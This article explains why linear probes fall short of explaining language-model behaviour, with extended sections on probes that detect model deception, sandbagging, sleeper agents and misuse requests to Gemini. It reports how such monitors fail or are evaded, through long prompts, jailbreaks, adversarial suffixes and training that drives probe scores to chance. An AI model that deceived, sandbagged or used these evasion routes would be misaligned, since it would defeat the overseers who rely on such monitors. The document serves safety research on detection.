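# The limits of linear probes for explaining language model behaviour, and the natural language readers proposed in their place

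## Linear probes and what an explanation of behaviour requires

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is false or whether a text concerns ambition. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool under that name to study what the middle layers of a network contribute. Probes have since become a standard tool in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. More recently, researchers have also trained language models to describe the same internal numbers in words. These natural language readers are also called verbalizers, decoders or oracles. Their appeal rests on the complaint that probes detect properties inside a model without explaining what the model did.

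*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, sometimes answered in Russian when the user had written the whole prompt in English. They answered other English prompts in Spanish or Arabic. A probe could show an engineer that something Russian was present inside the model before the first Russian word came out, but not why it was there.

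### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it:

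h (after this layer) = h (before it) + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the vector is the sum of the initial token vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel between the parts of the model. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, before the model writes anything.

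One of those numbers seldom means anything by itself. The residual stream has no special axes, so one could rotate its coordinate system and keep the same computation. Even in the parts of the network where the axes do matter, individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space along which some property varies.

### How a probe works

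A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h is the sum of each number in the activation times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z = w·h + b into a probability.

A small example uses three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and b = 0.2. Multiplying h and w entry by entry gives 2.0, −0.5 and −1.0, which sum to 0.5. Adding the bias gives a score of 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the probe classifies the property as present.

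In the same example, adding 1 to the first entry of h raises the score to 1.7, a probability of about 0.85. Adding (1, −2, 0) instead is a larger change, but it leaves the score at 0.7 because the effects of the two entries cancel. The probe's output depends only on the activation's component along w, so any information in the dimensions perpendicular to w has no effect on it.

To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property and runs them through the target model, the model under study. She stores the activation at a chosen layer and token, then adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. The target model does not change. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in *What are They Thinking?*. A language model wrote their examples in pairs that shared a sentence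 pattern. In one pair, the first speaker aims for a million followers and the second only wants the followers to see something. For ambition they had 11,854 examples, and the probe at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B classified 91% of the test examples correctly, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the result depended on a real link between activations and labels.

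Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so many studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, ten prompts with the property and ten without make 100 pairs, and if the positive prompt scores higher in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Chance is 0.5. A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. If it scores every negative example 0.6 and every positive one 0.7, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag every example.

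Both figures also depend on the test data. Abdelwahab and colleagues concede that they generated their training and test examples with the same language model and the same prompts, so 91% may overstate how well the probe would do on other data. Out-of-distribution testing addresses this by using data that differ in kind from the training data. For example, a "Russian" probe fitted on short chat questions could be tested on long programming sessions. If the probe relied on a cue that merely accompanied Russian in the chat data, its score would drop on those sessions.

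### Why single concepts suit a linear probe

A weighted sum is a simple tool, but it often works because language models seem to store many properties linearly. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to every feature a network uses, and the weak version only to some. The evidence supports only the weak version, since researchers have found features with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

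Theory partly explains why models represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of the underlying concepts. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this and similar proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained the mismatch. Capacity is less of a problem than one might expect. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from being able to recover them with a linear readout, and shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when both are required.

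Lee and colleagues also object to the weak version as a scientific claim. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always say that the feature in question is not one of the "some". They would replace it with separate claims, each about one feature in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The hypothesis would then not justify using probes in general. Each use would depend on its own claim, which the probe's test results help to check.

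When the assumption behind a linear probe holds, a few labels can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The experimenters used a small set of question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about doing something dangerous answered once with yes and once with no, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although none of the pairs contained the trigger or the misbehaviour. The experimenters explain that activations on the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Subtler properties may need far more examples.

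### Linear and non-linear probes

A researcher who finds a linear probe too weak can replace it with a small neural network, which adds one or more hidden layers between activation and output. Accuracy usually goes up, but a positive result is weaker evidence about the target model, because the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

Lee and colleagues review an experiment that illustrates the problem, using a small language model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, since the discs of the player about to move are black on Black's turn and white on White's. This relationship is an exclusive-or,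 which no weighted sum of two separate yes-or-no signals can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, so if trained on colours, it could combine the two facts itself. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model records each disc's colour, when it actually records which player the disc belongs to.

If a probe is flexible enough, its success is almost worthless as evidence. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can fit any causal model to even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. They advise using the simplest probe that works. A linear probe has little capacity to compute a property from other information, so when it succeeds, the network probably already represented the property in a readily usable form.

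"Probably" is needed because linear probes have the problem too. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations at layer 15 so that the ambition probe had 40 weights instead of 4,096, and accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They also averaged each example's raw token vectors, before any layer had processed them, and a linear probe still reached 87%. In short texts, the choice of words seems to reveal ambition with hardly any processing by the model. In 32-sentence stories, probes on the latest token's activation tracked where the concept appeared and disappeared, but averaging over the text lost this information.

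A failed linear probe needs equally careful interpretation. The probes for black and white scored 62–75% because the researchers had labelled the wrong property, not because the model lacked a representation of the board.

### What an explanation needs beyond detection

Suppose the engineer whose model gave the Russian replies trains a probe that perfectly predicts, several tokens ahead, when an answer will be in Russian. She can now intercept those answers. That is enough for some purposes, and Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground, since a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to reveal the mechanism behind it. An explanation of the replies would have to meet four further requirements.

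A method for explaining behaviour must be able to name a factor that nobody thought to label. Probes cannot do this because their training sets target characteristics that are "predefined and known in advance", in the words of *LPASS* (2025), a study of probes for finding software vulnerabilities. The engineer can train one probe for Russian place names, another for Cyrillic script and a third for talk of translation. If the cause is something else, she can at most rule out those three.

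Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to overcome this limit. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training uses no labels. It rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises the total size of the coefficients, so most of them end up at zero. A person or another language model then names each direction by inspecting the texts on which it is active. Because the naming comes after training, an SAE can find a concept that no one was looking for. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its output is still a weighted list of items from a fixed vocabulary, that the vocabulary has unpredictable gaps, and that it is sometimes difficult to work out what an item stands for.

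An explanation must also state how factors relate to each other. Suppose there are three English prompts. In one the user asks for a reply in Russian, in another the user's story has a character who speaks Russian, and in the last the user complains that a colleague keeps writing in Russian. A probe for "Russian" may well fire on all three, though only the first calls for a Russian answer. Probes for "user" and "request" would add more scores but would not show who requested what. An engineer could label the relation itself, "the user requests Russian", and train a probe on that, but someone must first think of the relation. The number of candidates also grows quickly, since 1,000 concepts form 999,000 ordered pairs for each kind of relation between two concepts.

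A model may also encode a property without using it. Lee and colleagues distinguish a claim about formation, that a property has become linearly readable in the activations, from a claim about use, that later computation relies on it to produce the output. Probes support only claims about formation. A strong "Russian" signal just before the reply might cause the switch, but it might also be a by-product of a process elsewhere in the network, or a leftover from earlier in the prompt that the later layers ignore.

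Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes. They replace h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The vector v can be the weights of a trained probe or the difference between two average activations. If subtracting the "Russian" direction brings the reply back to English, the direction has some influence on the choice of language. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that makes models more or less inclined to refuse requests, and caution that its success does not make it the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. If removing a direction has no effect, that also proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Adding a large "Russian" vector to an unrelated prompt and getting Russian text would show one way to produce a Russian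 answer, but the original answer may have come about differently.

Finally, an explanation should hold in new situations. A good account of the Russian replies would predict which other English prompts draw them and which edits to a prompt would stop them. It should also account for the Spanish and Arabic replies, which a probe for Russian does not help explain. Linear findings can fail to hold in new cases. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogy questions such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" by adding and subtracting vectors, but less than 30% on a larger collection of analogies. A result can also stop holding when the model changes, and the engineer's model was still in training. A detector can pass this test while failing the others, and a monitor that keeps working on unfamiliar material is useful even if no one can explain why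 the model produces the behaviour it detects.

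## Detecting deception with a linear probe

Safety researchers look for deception in activations because a monitor that reads only a model's text may miss a convincing lie. A probe could still detect the lie if the model's activations differ between lying and answering truthfully.

The best-known test of this idea is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers trained a probe on plain statements of fact, and it then detected a model hiding its insider trading.

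### Training on a pair of instructions

The Apollo researchers needed honest and deceptive activations that differed in as little else as possible. They took true statements and used each one twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after the same instruction with "dishonest" in place of "honest". They cut the end off each statement so that the rest could still lead to a true or a false claim. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses this design, and in one of its examples the reply stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".

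The probe receives only the activations of the reply, because the instruction contains the label. The reply is worded the same in both copies, so its activations can differ only because the attention modules have carried information forward from the instruction. The Apollo researchers take this difference to represent an intention to finish the sentence deceptively. A more cautious description is that the probe separates replies that follow an instruction to deceive from replies that follow an instruction to be honest. Much of the later dispute is about which description is right.

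The target model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. The researchers took activations from layer 22 and fitted the weights w and the bias b by logistic regression, the standard method for a probe with a sigmoid output. To score a new reply of n tokens, they averaged the scores of its tokens:

reply score = (1/n) × [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]

Their test scenarios differed greatly from the training data, which consisted only of simple facts under two instructions. In one, the model conceals that it has traded on inside information. In another, it sandbags, deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. A set called Roleplaying casts the model as a character with an incentive to lie. The probe still transferred remarkably well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging,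 and Bajwa and Poesio quote 0.964 for Roleplaying.

The result did not carry over to a smaller model. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes with the same kind of instruction pair on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the best score was only 0.71 on Roleplaying, compared with 0.99 on AI Liar, another of Apollo's test sets. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions of an example contain the same question and answer, and only the scenario in the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) makes the answer a lie. In Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ. This may explain the gap, because a probe that mainly registers the effect of the preceding instructions would do well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents truth more clearly, which is plausible, but they did not run the larger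 model.

### The cost and the errors of a working monitor

A working monitor needs a single cut-off. Engineers therefore decide what share of harmless cases they will accept flagging, called the false-positive rate, and then measure recall, the share of bad cases the probe catches at that cut-off. An AUROC of 0.96 does not determine how many lies a probe would catch with, say, one false alarm per hundred honest replies.

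The fullest account of such errors is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. These probes detect misuse by users rather than lies by the model, but a deception monitor would face the same practical problems. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into its user-facing Gemini services.

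A probe needs little extra computation because the target model has already computed the activations. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model already performs. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model prompted to classify the same requests. Their tests also show how much a probe's performance can drop when the input changes. They chose each probe's cut-off on separate data, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic.

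| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | False alarms, harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
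| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Jailbreaks are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. For the long prompts, the researchers hid harmful requests in code repositories. They built harmless prompts in the same way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simple linear probe fails on the long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request each score +10 and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest value of a moving average fixes this, but in a long harmless text that value is more likely to be high by chance. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

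An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it too failed on long prompts when trained on short ones. Training it on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose avoids this extra compute. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within sliding windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. This probe is no longer linear, but that hardly matters for a monitor.

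The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively.

False alarms matter as much as misses because attacks are rare. On short prompts, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, among a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the requests that score near either end of its scale, and the language model classifies the rest. One combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars of most settings overlap.

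### One kind of deception or several

The Apollo instruction pair is about dishonesty in general. If a model represented deception as a single concept, a probe trained on that pair should detect white lies, cover-ups and invented evidence equally well. Natarajan and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and token selection, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the token selection for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. The percentages show only that changing the instructions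 alters the probe far more than changing the facts does. They also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the experiment covered only three layers.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy. The pair for concealment, for example, contrasts being open about how one knows things with hiding it. On ten test sets, the probe from the general pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The single best probe, which they picked using a small set of held-out examples, averaged 0.721. When they chose the best taxonomy probe for each test set, the average rose to 0.797.

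That larger gain is a ceiling they calculated after the fact. For each test set, they ran all the taxonomy probes, compared the scores with the correct labels, and reported the highest AUROC. Someone running a monitor has no such labels and would have to choose a probe before knowing which one works. Picking the highest AUROC also inflates the gain through luck. If 16 probes were equally good and chance alone scattered their measured AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would score about 0.05 above the average.

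Two further checks suggest that luck does not explain everything. Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% for a probe chosen at random. They also generated new test sets, each with one known type of deception. The probe for that type beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than one would expect from the 0.108 figure.

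The sixteen types do not correspond to sixteen separate directions either. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave closely correlated scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The scores of the counterfeit probe, which was trained on invented sources, followed a different pattern from all the others.

In one of their examples, the system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the general probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies classifies it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would fit its below-chance AUROC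 of 0.374 on that test set, where it tended to score honest answers higher than lies.

*Rift* (2026) argues that representations of deception are much more unified. Activations from different models have different lengths and axes, so the study describes each activation by its similarity to 48 anchors that all the models share. In this common format, a probe trained on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which come from other developers. It also transferred between ways of eliciting the lie and between languages. The transfer between languages held when the experimenters padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones. But even if different models represent a prompted lie similarly, each could represent a concealed share trade quite differently from a prompted lie.

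The evidence on transfer within a single model is less encouraging. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using three datasets of false answers given on instruction, deceptive role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief. Nearly every probe scored above 0.98 on new examples from its own dataset. On the largest model, however, the probe trained on instructed false answers scored only 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. This is well below chance, which means the probe's output was still informative but reversed, and flipping it would have given 0.853. Retraining the probes at the layers that suited the new datasets did not help on average.

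Kumar concludes from these results that no single direction for deception exists. One of his arguments for this does not work. He showed that the first principal component of the activations alone gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but that component is the direction along which the activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector, and Kumar's own probes reached 0.998 or more on the instructed lies. The failures of transfer are better evidence against a universal direction, but they don't establish whether the model has no shared direction or the training data led each probe to a different one.

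### Repairs and the shifts they cover

If the training data are the problem, better data should help. Kumar tested this by telling the models to answer in eight different styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child and a robot. He first applied a probe trained on plain answers. On the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. He then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probes averaged 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest model.

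The added data explain only part of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983, because Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34 for the second experiment on the largest model. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so the varied training data added about 0.06. The low first score seems to have come more from the choice of layer than from the narrow training data.

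Kumar also found a reason to doubt that his probes detect lies. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model was told to lie but answered correctly. On the largest model, the probe scored 0.998 with these examples and 1.000 with the successful lies. It responds to the state that the instruction puts the model in, whether or not the model then lies. One could call that state an intention to deceive, but a probe that only recognised deceptive instructions would give the same result.

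Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this problem more sharply in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked models factual questions under the ordinary assistant prompt and again under 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Their replication of Apollo's instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But in that test, a persona prompt preceded all of the false answers and none of the true ones. When they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC dropped to 0.438.

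They suspected that the probe confuses truth with following instructions. To check, they created questions with a formatting instruction, such as putting the answer in square brackets, where the wrong answer was in the requested format and the correct answer was not. The format would not have affected a probe that measured truth. This probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one.

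To fix the probe, von Klinski and colleagues break this link in the training data. Besides ordinary true and false statements, the new training set contains questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. They label each answer by whether it is factually correct, so an obedient answer can be false and a disobedient one true. The resulting linear probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on the brackets test. They admit that the perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove this confusion, so the persona result is more informative.

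The repair by von Klinski and colleagues also changes the probe's target from deceptive intent to falsehood. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther and nobody intends to deceive. Their probe would therefore presumably miss a deception made up entirely of true statements, which a probe for deceptive intent is supposed to catch.

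Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training data unchanged and restricted the directions the probe could use. An ordinary probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations from Apollo's Roleplaying set scored 0.706 on reports that hide insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then computed the first 100 principal components of the training activations and searched for the combination that transferred best. The probe reached 0.929 on the insider trading reports with about 15 components, and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Like Natarajan and colleagues' 0.108, these figures are upper bounds, because the search used labelled examples from the target set.

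To choose components without such labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe them. For each component, they collected the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how likely that contrast was to hold in other settings. Nineteen components received the highest rating the model gave in both of two runs. A probe restricted to them scored 0.881 on the insider trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the ceiling. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. Choosing components by their descriptions thus improved the probe, at least for one model and one training set. Nobody has checked whether the descriptions are accurate, and the improvement does not show that they are, because a component can be useful even if the language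 model misdescribes it.

Of the possible shifts, these repairs best handle changes in the style of an answer. Von Klinski and colleagues add the case of a model that plays a character with false beliefs about simple facts. Even there, they expect other misleading cues to appear. On Gemma 4, a probe that uses the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading cues, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

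Results are mixed when the type of deception changes. Kumar tested his augmented probes only on instructed lies, so his results don't show whether adding styles helps with other types. With chosen components, a probe trained on role-play transferred to insider trading but barely to sandbagging. Kumar also planned a sandbagging test, but it required questions that a model answered correctly when honest and incorrectly on request, and he found at most one usable example per model.

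Deliberate evasion is an even harder problem. Kumar cites work in which adversarial text appended to a prompt cut probes' recall almost to zero, and other work in which a model learned through training to keep deceiving while its probe scores fell to chance. None of these three studies tested a repaired probe against either method of evasion. They also provide little evidence about very long inputs, where the simple Gemini probe failed.

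The most important gap in the evidence concerns models that deceive without being told to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Telling a model to lie provides a label, but the instruction is also the cue that misleads the probe. When a model deceives without being told to, researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it believed and what it was trying to do. Until they have labelled examples of this kind of deception, they cannot tell how well a probe trained on instructed lies would detect it.

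### What a correct alarm leaves out

Suppose the Boeing spokesperson had answered "No" and a probe had correctly flagged the lie. The probe's output would be a high score on the activations of that one-word answer. Someone who saw only the score could not tell that the model was concealing Boeing's knowledge of the software problems, that it was misleading the airline executive, or that it was doing so because of the instruction to protect the company.

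Replacing the general probe with sixteen specialised ones would help a little in identifying the type of lie. If the probe for lies told under pressure fires, for example, that suggests a motive. But the scores of many specialised probes rise and fall together, and the probe for the type of lie being told is often not among the highest scoring, so which probe fires is a poor guide to the type of lie.

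Even when a probe correctly flags a lie, this does not establish that the direction it relies on produced the lie. Bajwa and Poesio added deception directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it replied to prompts meant to elicit honest answers. Another language model rated the replies for deceptiveness from 1 to 10, and the average rating on the two unfamiliar test sets changed by at most 1.4 points. On Roleplaying, the strongest of these directions had a clearer effect on the model's own yes-or-no verdict about whether an honest transcript was deceptive. A direction can therefore influence how a model judges deception without making the model much more deceptive.

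In the Boeing case, an investigator could work out the rest from the conversation, since the prompt names the company, the listener and the motive. Other lies leave no such evidence in the text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses a benchmark that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief the lie concerns. Standard detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. An alarm is therefore least reliable when the investigator has no other evidence.

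## What a high probe score shows about a model

A high score shows that a classifier can separate two sets of activations. That can happen even if the model does not represent the property the researcher had in mind, as with the deception probes that responded to an instruction rather than to a lie. It can also happen if the model represents the property but does not use it. Researchers test for these possibilities by training the probe on meaningless labels, deleting the information it uses from the activations, and removing the clues in the text.

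### Training the probe on random labels

By 2019, probes could predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with about 97% accuracy, which seemed to show that the models had learned grammar. But *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that the probe itself might have learned the grammar from its roughly 40,000 labelled training sentences.

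They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might count as a conjunction in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can only work out from the activation which word it is looking at and memorise the tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as

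selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags this well could have memorised the real ones too, so its 97.3% accuracy on them is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, though even that probe got 71.2% of the random tags right.

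Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

A control task is a stricter test than shuffling the labels, which is what Abdelwahab and colleagues did for their ambition probe. Shuffling gives each example an unrelated label, so nothing a probe memorises in training helps it on new examples, and accuracy falls to chance for almost any probe. In a control task, each word has the same random tag in the training and test data, so memorising the tags raises the probe's score.

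Low selectivity is hard to interpret because it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts to get the property out of the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for accuracy on random labels. The doubt seems justified, because a probe can look up a memorised tag only if the activation makes the word easy to identify.

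Researchers still use control labels and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether patching an activation into another run will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To rule this out, the study also trains control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

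A probe can be highly selective without detecting the target property, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode it. If every harmful prompt in a dataset contained the word "bomb" and no harmless prompt did, a linear probe that detects the word would score perfectly on the real labels and at chance on shuffled control labels. It would be highly selective without detecting harm. Control labels can expose a probe that memorises, but they can't show which regularity in the real data the probe has picked up, or whether the model uses it.

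### Deleting what the probe reads

If a model needs a property to do its task, deleting that property from its activations should make it do worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT, a model from Google that predicts words from their context. The test starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights define a direction. With that direction scaled to length 1 and written as u, the researcher replaces every activation h with

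h′ = h − (h·u)u

The new activation has no component along u, so the old probe can no longer distinguish the examples. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the researcher trains one, deletes its direction too, and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many classes, each round deletes one direction per class. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations, and the researcher measures how much its performance has changed.

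Deleting directions from a model's activations harms its performance regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the other, they attached the correct label for the deleted property to each altered activation and retrained the final part of the model. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

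The probe for basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reached 92.3% accuracy. Deleting this information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting random directions only reduced it to 89.7%. The probe for where phrases begin reached 85.1%, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted this information, BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT apparently did not use the information, even though a probe could decode it from BERT's activations. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by deletion, although a correlation would be hard to detect from six data points.

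The result for phrases comes from an easy task, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These experiments altered only the last layer. When the researchers deleted the information from earlier layers with the word hidden, the middle layers mattered most. A finding that a model does not use a property therefore applies only to the task and layer tested.

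#### Deleting too much

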